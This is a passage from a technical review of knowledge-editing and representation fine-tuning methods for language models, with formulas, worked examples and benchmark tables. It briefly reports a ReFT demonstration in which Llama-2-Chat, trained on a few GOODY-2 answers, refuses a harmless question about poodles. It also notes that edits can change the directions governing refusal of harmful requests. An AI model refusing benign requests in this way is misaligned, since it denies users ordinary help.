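The effect on hidden representations is clearest for ROME, a locate-then-edit method. Such methods first use gradient descent to find an output vector for one MLP matrix that would produce the new answer, then solve for a weight change that yields this vector. Gupta, Fang and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT2-XL with ROME and ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model. The hidden representations kept their usual length up to layer 17 but shrank in later layers, and after 2,000 edits those at layer 40 were little more than half as long as before. They had also moved, and simple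 classifiers that could tell the unedited model's layers apart almost perfectly began to assign the edited model's vectors to the wrong layers.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) explains why such edits succeed at first and do harm later. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a layer with larger weights contributes more to the final answer. Larger weights in the edited layer help the new fact override the old one, but they also make that layer outweigh information from other layers that unrelated tasks need. The norm of the edited weights, a measure of their overall size, grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT, a locate-then-edit method for many facts at once, and to twice its original value with AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge.

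Their remedy penalises growth in the norm and stops optimising a fact early, once it is the model's most probable answer. Without early stopping, some methods raised the probability of edited facts to 0.98 or more, compared with about 0.5 for facts the model already knew. With both measures, models kept their general ability through 10,000 edits. Early stopping also helped on its own, so the norm is probably only part of the problem.

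Weight growth can also reinforce itself. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), the output vectors that locate-then-edit methods aim for grew with the weights, which led to larger updates. The drift in hidden representations increased sharply between 100 and 500 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) followed models through 10,000 edits and found that accuracy on a sentiment test fell as the weights drifted. Both accuracy and weights stayed fairly stable when the sequential updates were equivalent to solving for all the edits together.

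### MALMEN: solving for many edits together

Tan and colleagues had already applied joint solving to editor networks in MALMEN. It uses the same editor architecture as MEND but combines the edits differently. MEND adds up the weight changes for all tokens, so changes meant for similar inputs can cancel out. MALMEN first works out what each change was supposed to achieve. If the editor proposes the weight change Sⱼ for a token with input uⱼ, the intended shift in the output is dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ. MALMEN then looks for one weight change S that comes as close as possible to all these shifts:

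minimise Σⱼ ‖Suⱼ − dⱼ‖² + λ‖S‖²

The second term keeps S small, and training sets the value of λ. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix U and the intended shifts as the columns of D, the solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A case with two edits shows the difference. Let the inputs be u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and suppose a single output should rise by 1 for u₁ and fall by 1 for u₂. The separate weight changes are (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6).

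| How the edits are combined | Weight change | Shift for u₁ | Shift for u₂ | Norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.63 |
| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.67, −2) | 0.67 | −0.67 | 2.11 |

Summing leaves each edit with a fifth of its intended effect. Least squares can recover the full effect, but it makes the weight change five times as large, and norm growth damages the model. The λ term makes the change smaller but gives up some of the effect.

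With 512 simultaneous zsRE edits on GPT-2, MALMEN succeeded on 99.7 per cent of edit prompts, against 52.2 per cent when Tan and colleagues summed the parameter shifts for each edit instead of combining them by least squares. On GPT-J they made up to 16,384 edits at once, and the largest run took about 12 hours including training, compared with 34 for MEMIT. However, such a batch changes the model's weights only once, so the editor never has to work on weights that earlier edits have changed. When Li and colleagues applied MALMEN in 400 successive batches, it succeeded on 10 per cent of zsRE edits with Llama-3-8B and 47 per cent with Gemma-2-9B.

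### RLEdit and HiEdit: training on whole sequences

RLEdit, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains the editor under the conditions it will face. The program applies a long series of edits to the model, always computing the next gradient with the current weights. At each step t it calculates a reward:

rₜ = −(L_base + L_back + η‖Δₜ‖²)

L_base has the same two parts as MEND's training loss, one for paraphrases and one for unrelated inputs. L_back applies the same loss to the previous k edits, multiplied by a factor μ for each step back. If μ were 0.5, the previous edit would count half as much as the current one, and the edit before that a quarter. The last term penalises large weight changes. The program adds up the rewards and adjusts the editor only at the end of the sequence, so the editor learns from many different states of the model. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement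 learning, although the program computes gradients of the total reward directly, much as in ordinary training.

After the same 8,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, RLEdit scored 89.4 on edit prompts, 87.3 on paraphrases and 44.8 on unrelated questions. The 44.8 is better than it looks, because the unedited model scored only 38.9 on unrelated zsRE questions in tests reported in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The measure evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones.

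Li and colleagues also added their training procedure to the older methods and made 2,000 edits in 20 batches. The scores rose by an average of 22.89 per cent for MEND and 51.86 per cent for MALMEN. These are presumably percentage points, since several of the starting scores were close to zero. The smaller gain for MEND suggests that training on sequences can't fully compensate for summing weight changes that interfere with each other.

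*HiEdit* adds its layer-selecting network to RLEdit. The selector takes the u and δ vectors from all the candidate layers as input, scores each layer and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Its reward is the result of editing only those layers minus the result of editing all of them, so it learns to leave out layers whose changes do more harm than good. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by an average of 8.48 per cent while changing half as many layers per edit. This fits the idea that different facts depend on different layers, but editing fewer layers also changes the weights less overall, which could help wherever the facts are stored.

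### UltraEdit: no trained editor

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, do without an editor network. Their method takes the same two vectors as MEND, u and δ, from the token where the answer appears. It normalises them to ū and δ̄ using means and standard deviations that it updates with every batch. The intended shift for each edit is then

d = −η‖ū‖²δ̄

where η is a fixed step size. UltraEdit combines these shifts by least squares, as MALMEN does, with λ set to 1.

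This is very close to MALMEN with an untrained editor. An editor that returns its normalised input unchanged, as MEND's does at the start of training, would give a shift of −η(ū · u)δ̄. Gu and colleagues also tested this variant, and after 20,000 zsRE edits it succeeded on 74 per cent of edit prompts, averaged over three models, compared with 84 per cent for the standard version. So most of what a trained editor achieves in long sequences seems possible without training one.

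The normalisation has to be updated constantly. When Gu and colleagues froze the means and standard deviations, success dropped from 84.47 to 1.11 per cent and the score on unrelated questions fell almost to zero. This is the most direct evidence that outdated statistics can severely damage a model. MEND's statistics are also fixed.

Removing normalisation altogether lowered success to 36.15 per cent, which is exactly the average score of the three unedited models in the tests by Ma and colleagues. The edits had failed to change the models but hadn't made them collapse.

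Gu and colleagues also used UltraEdit to make 2 million edits to Llama-3-8B, using a dataset they built for the purpose. Afterwards, the model gave the new answer to 83 per cent of the edit prompts. They tested general abilities after 20,000 edits, when the model performed almost as well as before, but not after 2 million.

### Why up-to-date normalisation keeps long sequences stable

Ma and colleagues set out to explain why this kind of normalisation, which they call lifelong normalisation, works so well. After a batch of n edits, the running mean m moves towards the batch's own mean z̄:

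m_new = m_old + (n/N)(z̄ − m_old)

N is the number of edits so far, including the current batch. When a batch of 100 brings the total to 10,000, the mean moves 1 per cent of the way.

Their explanation splits each gradient vector into a part common to all edits and a part specific to each edit, δ = μ + ζ (here μ is the true average, not RLEdit's decay factor). If the common part stayed in, every edit would push the weights in the same direction, as in the case where the norm reached 4,000. Subtracting an accurate running mean removes most of the common part. The specific parts of unrelated edits tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the edits then interfere less with each other. Dividing by the standard deviation, together with the least-squares penalty, limits the size of each update. Small updates change the gradients slowly, so the running mean stays accurate for the next batch.

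Early edits should therefore help later ones, because they improve the running statistics. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by applying the second half of a sequence of edits with and without the first half. The later edits worked better when they followed the earlier ones. Consecutive updates were also almost perpendicular with normalisation and far from perpendicular without it.

The mathematical proof is less conclusive. It assumes that the average gradient changes less and less as editing goes on, which is close to what the proof is supposed to explain. Ma and colleagues checked this assumption by tracking how much their running estimates changed, but the formula makes the running mean change less as N grows, even if the true average keeps drifting.

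StableEdit extends UltraEdit with warm-up edits before the main sequence and a normalisation that also removes correlations between the entries of δ. It raised success on 20,000 zsRE edits from 85.3 to 87.4 per cent with Mistral-7B. Removing lifelong normalisation from RLEdit also caused a steep drop in performance, so RLEdit's success can't come only from its training on sequences of edits.

### The challenge from ordinary fine-tuning

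All these remedies are based on the belief that plain fine-tuning can't handle long series of edits. Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute its poor results to memorising one fact at a time. They compared this with making repeated passes through all the facts, keeping the batch size at one and the other settings the same. They tested four versions of fine-tuning on three models and two datasets, and used 1,000 edits in the learning-dynamics test.

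With FT-M, a common fine-tuning baseline, success on zsRE rose from 41 to 100 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 59 to 99.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. With AdaLoRA, which trains a low-rank update, it rose from 4 to 91 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The other two versions stayed close to zero, one because it trains only on the last token of the answer and the other because it changes too few parameters. Yang and colleagues also tracked five groups of edits during training. The early groups' scores fell as training moved on to later groups when the model learned one fact at a time, but all five groups improved together when it made repeated passes.

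Changing the order did not prevent damage to general abilities. Llama-3-8B's average score on general tasks fell from 57 before editing to 39 after editing with FT-M. Batch updates reduced the damage, probably because averaging over several facts gives a steadier gradient.

They then looked for the best place to edit. In Llama-3-8B they tried 160 locations, with five choices of component in each of 32 layers. Almost all gave near-perfect success on the edit prompts. Edits to early layers worked best on paraphrases, while edits to later layers did less harm to general abilities. For this model they chose a single MLP matrix in layer 22.

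The resulting method, LocFT-BF, competed with RLEdit and UltraEdit on 3,000 zsRE edits. The models had to write out each answer unaided.

| Model (general score before editing) | Method | Edit prompts, % | Paraphrases, % | General score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (57.3) | LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| | RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 |
| | UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 |
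| Mistral-7B (44.8) | LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 49.6 | 42.7 |
| | RLEdit | 26.1 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| | UltraEdit | 40.4 | 23.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (58.5) | LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |
| | RLEdit | 54.6 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| | UltraEdit | 40.1 | 19.8 | 59.3 |

UltraEdit scored 34.9 per cent on Llama-3-8B, far below the 90 per cent that Gu and colleagues reported for 20,000 edits. The stricter scoring probably accounts for much of the gap.

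After 100,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF kept its near-perfect success on edit prompts and preserved general abilities, but its success on paraphrases declined. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, general abilities fell sharply after about 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF was also tested on a model with 72 billion parameters, but with only 1,000 edits. Its success rate was about 99 per cent, and the model's general score fell by roughly one point.

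The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF returns to every fact on each pass, whereas UltraEdit processes each fact only once. If corrections arrive over months, anyone using fine-tuning has to store the old ones and train on them again, or risk overwriting them. Yang and colleagues reply that real edits seldom arrive strictly one at a time and that their routine can add new batches as they come.

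When many corrections are available at once, these results give little reason to train an editor network. Fine-tuning succeeds more often on the edit prompts, takes less than a second per edit and needs no sample edits. There is still reason to use a learned editor when a single correction has to carry over to new wordings, because the editor has already trained on paraphrases. Even in the large tests, RLEdit did better than LocFT-BF on rephrased prompts for Qwen2.5-7B on two of the three datasets, scoring 19 per cent against 12 on CounterFact and 59 against 53 on WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata. Yang and colleagues expect that adding paraphrases to the fine-tuning data would close such gaps, since their method trained on only one question per fact.

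## How ReFT changes hidden representations

The methods described so far store each correction in the model's weights, where it can interfere with other answers and later corrections. ReFT instead edits hidden representations. It comes from interpretability work in which researchers swap pieces of these representations between inputs to learn what information each piece carries.

### Swapping part of a representation

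In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then copies part of a hidden representation from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. If the copied part holds one specific piece of information, the output should change as if only that information had changed in the base input.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that answers "true" only when both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden neurons compute

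h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. To test whether h₁ stores the first input, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ does store it, copying h₁ from the source should change the answer to "true".

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
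| Base, (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source, (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with h₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ copied from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying h₁ fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The first input is still present in the hidden representation, since 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁, but it lies along a direction that involves both neurons. A distributed interchange intervention swaps the value along a direction of this kind:

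DII(h, s) = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the base vector, s is the source vector, and each row of R is a direction to swap. In the example, R = (0.94, 0.34), so Rh = 0 and Rs = 1. The intervention adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector, which gives the last row of the table.

### Learning which part to swap

In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by gradient descent. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using and works out what the output should be after each swap. DAS then adjusts R until the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS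 as activation patching (another name for swapping) in a transformed basis.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, C) is false. In the network's first layer, up to 100 per cent of swaps had the predicted effect. A brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60 per cent.

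The method also scored 100 per cent on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, but this did not show that BERT had stored the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car", itself. Geiger and colleagues could almost perfectly split the part of the representation that seemed to encode the relation into two parts, each of which identified one of the words.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough dimensions, a search can find directions that control a network's output even if the network has learned nothing about the task. This matters for ReFT because it searches for directions in much the same way.

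### From a swap to a learned edit

A swap needs a source input to copy from. The main version of ReFT, called LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), replaces the source value Rs with a value computed from h itself:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If h has d entries, R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, and b has r entries. The rank r is the number of directions along which the edit can change h. Rh contains the current values of h along these directions, and Wh + b contains the new values. Multiplying the difference, Wh + b − Rh, by Rᵀ gives a vector with d entries, which ReFT adds to h.

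The rows of R are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular to one another. In matrix form, RRᵀ = I. Multiplying the edited vector by R therefore gives

RΦ(h) = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

so the new values replace the old ones completely. Along any direction v perpendicular to the rows of R, nothing changes, because v · Rᵀ(…) = 0. A rank-8 edit to a vector with 4,096 entries leaves 4,088 independent directions untouched in that layer. Later layers mix all the directions together, so the effect does not stay confined to eight of them.

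For example, let R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0, 0) and b = 2. For h = (0.5, 1, −1), the current value Rh is 0.5 and the new value is 2, so the edit adds 1.5 to the first entry and gives (2, 1, −1). Because W is zero, every input ends up with a first entry of 2. If W is not zero, the new value can depend on the input.

| h before the edit | W = (0, 0, 0), b = 2 | W = (0, 1, 0), b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) | (3, 1, −1) |
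| (−3, 0.2, 4) | (2, 0.2, 4) | (2.2, 0.2, 4) |

The directions that ReFT edits need not line up with single neurons. For example, with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = 0 and b = 2, the vector (0.5, 1, −1) becomes (1.04, 1.72, −1). The edit changes two entries so that the vector's component along R, 0.6 × 1.04 + 0.8 × 1.72, equals 2.

R and W each have rd parameters and b has r, so each intervention has 2rd + r. That is 7 in the three-entry example and 32,772 for a rank-4 intervention on vectors with 4,096 entries. *ReFT* describes training an intervention of this size for Llama-2-Chat on five answers from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. Training took less than 30 seconds, and the edited model then declined to say whether poodles or doodles are cuter.

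### Where the edit goes and how it learns

An intervention consists of the function Φ, a set P of token positions and a layer l. It replaces the vector h at each position in P at layer l with Φ(h). A model can have many interventions, as long as no two edit the same position in the same layer.

ReFT usually edits the first p tokens of the prompt (the prefix) and the last s tokens (the suffix). If each word and the question mark in "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" is one token, then with p = 2 and s = 2 the program edits the vectors for "Who", "is", "UK" and "?". If a prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, the program reduces both numbers so that the two groups do not overlap. Otherwise it always edits p + s positions, so the extra computation does not grow with prompt length. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), editing only some positions also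 means that the edit cannot be folded into the weights, because the weights treat every position alike.

The program does not edit the tokens of the answer, but an edit to the prompt can still affect them, because the model stores attention data for every prompt token in a key-value cache and uses it to generate each new token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt-only interventions as working mainly by editing this cache indirectly. An edit to the last prompt token also has a more direct effect, since the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position.

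Interventions in the same layer can be tied, meaning that they share parameters, or untied. *ReFT* formally defines the untied version as having a separate function for every position, but in its practical advice it describes tying as sharing parameters between the prefix and the suffix, which halves their number. The reported parameter counts fit the second description.

ReFT training minimises the usual loss, −log p(a | x), summed over the tokens of the answer, with the interventions switched on. The model predicts each token given the correct earlier ones. Gradients pass back through the frozen layers but update only R, W and b. For classification with models like BERT, ReFT also trains a small classifier on top of the model. ReFT needs a new training run for every task, whereas MEND trains an editor once and then applies it to new corrections.

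### DiReFT and what each part contributes

DiReFT is a simpler version that drops both the orthonormal rows and the subtraction of Rh:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

This makes training faster. DiReFT resembles LoRA, except that it acts on hidden representations at selected positions. With W₁ = 0, b = 2 and W₂ = (1, 0, 0), DiReFT adds 2 to the first entry instead of setting it to 2, so (0.5, 1, −1) becomes (2.5, 1, −1).

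The two formulas can express exactly the same edits. The bracket in LoReFT equals (W − R)h + b. Training can set W freely, so W − R can be any matrix of the same size. The rows of W₂ can be rewritten as combinations of orthonormal rows, with W₁ and b adjusted to match. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* also treats both as affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) of rank at most r. Any difference in their results must therefore come from the training process, including its settings.

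In *ReFT* the researchers compared several versions on four arithmetic datasets. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Function | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set to a constant: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| No subtraction: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Setting the values to a constant worked better than adding a constant to them, and letting the new values depend on h helped further. Once W is in the formula, subtracting Rh makes almost no difference, as expected from the algebra. Orthonormal rows also mattered little here. LoReFT without them scored 42.4 and 49.0. DiReFT scored slightly lower, but it used its own training settings, which may explain the gap.

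### Results in 2024

The original experiments tested ReFT on whole tasks. The researchers compared it mainly with LoRA, whose scores they took from earlier papers. Later work applied ReFT to facts, for example *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025).

| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 |
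| Commonsense reasoning, accuracy | Llama-3-8B | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Instruction following, win rate | Llama-2-7B | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Language understanding, average score | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Arithmetic reasoning, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning, accuracy | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 |

On commonsense reasoning with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT outscored LoRA on average while training fewer parameters, equal to 0.031 per cent of the model's total against 0.826 per cent for LoRA. LoReFT used one rank-8 intervention in each of the model's 32 layers, about 2.1 million parameters in all. It trained for more passes over the data than LoRA, but still averaged 79.5 with the same number of passes. About a third of its lead over LoRA came from HellaSwag, one of the eight datasets, where LoReFT scored 93.1 and LoRA 78.1. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT, with an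 average of 78.1.

For instruction following, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Full fine-tuning won 80.9% of the comparisons. LoReFT won more, and still won 81.9% when trained on only 1,000 examples.

Arithmetic was the exception, with LLaMA-7B scoring 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers suggest that an intervention on the prompt loses influence as the output gets longer. They also cite the greater difficulty of the problems. Length can't be the full explanation, because LoReFT did well on the instruction-following test, which also involved long answers.

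### How much text one intervention can hold

The researchers tested how much information an intervention can carry by trying to store a book in one. They trained a rank-1 intervention in a single layer, on the last token of a short, arbitrary prompt. They left out W, so the intervention set one value to a constant, as in the example with b = 2. For LLaMA-7B this takes 4,097 parameters, 4,096 for R and one for b.

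The edited LLaMA-7B reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error, and the edit worked in most layers. Beyond 2,048 tokens the model failed abruptly, possibly because it had never processed longer texts in pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on lengths up to 2,560.

Much of this text probably came from the model's weights. The book was very likely in the pretraining data, so the intervention may have served mainly as a cue. Recall was much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the words, and neither model could recover more than 128 random tokens. That limit is a better guide to how much new text the intervention itself can supply.

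A second test used many prompts instead of one, each with a different identification number, and the model had to answer with a random token assigned to that number. A rank-1 intervention could reliably store up to 256 such pairs, with near-perfect recall in layer 20 of the larger model. If W was absent here too, the edited value was the same for all 256 prompts. The later layers must then have combined the edit with information that distinguished the prompts and that the intervention had not changed. Storing pairs this way depends heavily on computations that the frozen model already performs.

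An intervention can also learn separate skills in separate directions. The researchers divided a rank-8 intervention into two halves, training one to complete sentences in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both halves active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions in German. They gave only a few sample answers, so it is unclear how reliably this works.

### What remains unexplained

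*ReFT* does not establish why such small edits work. It suggests that the important effects may arise in the computations that follow the edit, where the intervention could create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones, but it does not trace these effects.

LoReFT is derived from DAS, but the two methods insert different kinds of values. A DAS swap inserts a value that the network computes for another input, and it tests a stated hypothesis about what that value means. LoReFT inserts Wh + b, which is trained only to lower the loss and which the model might never produce on its own. A successful LoReFT intervention therefore shows that a set of directions can control the output, but not that the model normally uses them to store the relevant information.

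Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer a partial explanation based on LoRA. They split the vectors that LoRA adds inside the model into an average, which is the same for every input, and a remainder, which varies. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the average alone preserved 85 per cent of LoRA's gain in accuracy. They then trained only one constant vector per layer and added it at every position, which scored 74.6 per cent, against 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the unadapted models. They conclude that the model already has most of the ability needed for a task and that adaptation mainly activates it.

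Their results also support editing only the prompt's representations, as ReFT does. LoRA kept 83 per cent of its gain when it was active only while the model processed the prompt, but 12 per cent when it was active only while the model generated the answer.

The findings are harder to reconcile with the arithmetic comparison above, in which adding a constant was the worst option by a wide margin. Those tests used older models, edited only some of the prompt tokens and required written-out reasoning, and any of these differences might explain the conflict. Gröger and colleagues also found that the average preserved less of the gain, 74 per cent, on tasks with an arbitrary rule that the model could learn only from the new data, such as a letter cipher.

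In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) connect representation edits with weight edits. For any one input, a weight update amounts to adding a vector to the layer's output. They show that a small edit to the input of an MLP layer can imitate changes to the layer's first matrices but not to its last one, whereas an edit after the layer can account for both. They favour editing the output of the whole block, and report accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning and better results than ReFT. However, the code example in *ReFT* also edits the block's output, so location alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

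### Later changes to the mechanism

Some extensions keep the LoReFT formula and add a control to it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) multiplies the edit by an adjustable factor. In the example with b = 2, a factor of 0.5 would move the first entry from 0.5 to 1.25, halfway to its target. The formula does not prevent an edit from changing the directions that govern whether a model refuses harmful requests, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) addresses this safety problem.

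*Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) changes ReFT's mechanism to address the weak arithmetic results. The method, BREP, multiplies each entry of h by a learned number and adds a learned vector. It edits h only at the first few tokens of the answer and trains only on the opening tokens of each worked solution. During training, a feedback controller keeps the added vector close to a chosen size. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

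| Model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

LoReFT made all three models 6 to 8 points less accurate than they were without fine-tuning. These scores suggest that LoReFT's edits don't simply fade, since accuracy should then return to roughly its level without fine-tuning. The training data is an unlikely cause of the drop, because LoRA did no harm with the same data.

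Liang and colleagues attribute the harm to poor opening steps and disturbed numbers. They had a model with interventions write the start of a solution and the original model finish it. The longer this start was, the further accuracy fell below what the original model achieved alone. They also found that many interventions shifted the hidden representations along the direction that encodes the size of numbers, by enough to cause errors in addition. However, confused or forgotten numbers made up only 18.4 per cent of all mistakes. Liang and colleagues studied RED, an earlier method that edits the representations of every token, including those in the answer. Errors can therefore build up in a way that they may not in LoReFT, which edits only the prompt's representations.

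BREP avoids the damage, but it improves on the original by less than one point for two of the three models. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing any one of BREP's three components lowered the score by 1.8 to 2.8 points.

Bao and colleagues kept ReFT's prefix and suffix positions but simplified the function to h + αv, where v is a learned direction and α a learned strength. Their method, PrOSV, makes a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. Editing the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best balance between including the concept and answering well. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 2, PrOSV trained with an ordinary language-modelling loss scored 0.76 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and 0.86 with the 9-billion-parameter one. A rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.70 and 0.78, so a constant vector was enough for this task.

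Restricting the edit to the prompt also did less damage to other abilities. When Bao and colleagues added a vector at every token, including those of the answer, the larger Gemma model's accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 93 to 9 per cent. With PrOSV, it dropped to 68 per cent. In both Gemma models, however, when prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, editing four tokens had less influence than editing every token. In the larger model Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV still scored higher, at 1.04 against 0.75.

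## Why a ReFT edit to one fact spills over to others

A ReFT intervention trained to change one answer also runs on every other prompt. Suppose an intervention makes a model answer "Boris Johnson" to the question about the British prime minister. When a user asks who the president of France is, the intervention applies the same function at the same token positions, so it changes the hidden representations for that question too. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of this spillover is unavoidable because ReFT's formula is too simple to shift the representations of one fact and its paraphrases a long way while leaving those of neighbouring facts in place.

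### The theorem and its proof

Grouping the terms that contain h turns the LoReFT formula, Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), into

Φ(h) = h + Hh + Rᵀb, where H = Rᵀ(W − R)

H, R and b are the same for every prompt, and the proof uses no other property of ReFT.

Liu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the model gives the new answer whenever the edited representation reaches some target value t. They apply this assumption only to facts that ReFT can edit, and leave open whether some corrections are possible only by changing weights. The second is that every fact has a "stable ball" around its representation, and moving the representation in any direction by less than the ball's radius leaves the fact intact.

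Let h₀ be the representation of the edit prompt before the edit, so that t = Φ(h₀), and let D be the distance from h₀ to t. Let h₁ be the representation of an unrelated fact. The balls around h₀, t and h₁ have radii ε₀, εₜ and ε₁. Suppose the edit has good generality, meaning that Φ moves every point in the ball around h₀ into the ball around t. Suppose also that the unrelated fact is a close neighbour, at a distance of exactly ε₀ + ε₁, so that its ball just touches the ball around h₀. According to the theorem, if

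ε₁ < ε₀(D − ε₀ − εₜ) / (2ε₀ + εₜ)

then the edit moves h₁ out of its own ball. The proof takes four steps.

1. For any h, subtracting the formula for h₀ from the formula for h cancels the constant, which leaves Φ(h) − t = (I + H)(h − h₀). Because of the generality condition, I + H can't stretch any vector by a factor of more than εₜ/ε₀.
2. H is the difference between I + H and I. By the triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths), H stretches vectors by a factor of at most εₜ/ε₀ + 1.
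3. The edit moves the unrelated representation by Φ(h₁) − h₁ = (t − h₀) + H(h₁ − h₀). The first part has length D, and the second part can cancel at most (εₜ/ε₀ + 1)(ε₀ + ε₁) of it.
4. The shift is therefore at least D − (εₜ/ε₀ + 1)(ε₀ + ε₁). Requiring this to be greater than ε₁, and solving for ε₁, gives the bound.

For example, let ε₀ and εₜ both be 1 and let the target be 5 away. The bound is then (5 − 2)/3 = 1, so the edit breaks any fact that lies at the stated distance and has a ball of radius less than 1. If a fact has a radius of 0.5 and lies at a distance of 1.5, H can cancel at most 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the 5, so the fact moves by at least 2, which is four times its radius.

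A one-dimensional example shows where the conflict comes from. The edit prompt is at 0, the target is at 5 and the unrelated fact is at 1.5. Any function of ReFT's form that sends 0 to 5 is a straight line, Φ(x) = 5 + kx. Paraphrases must end up between 4 and 6, and the unrelated fact must stay between 1 and 2.

| Slope k | Edit prompt, at 0 | Paraphrase, at 0.9 | Unrelated fact, at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
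| 1 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| −2.33 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

With a slope of 1, the edit adds 5 to every point, so the paraphrase and the unrelated fact move as far as the prompt does. Only the steepest line leaves the unrelated fact in place, but it puts the paraphrase outside the target's ball.

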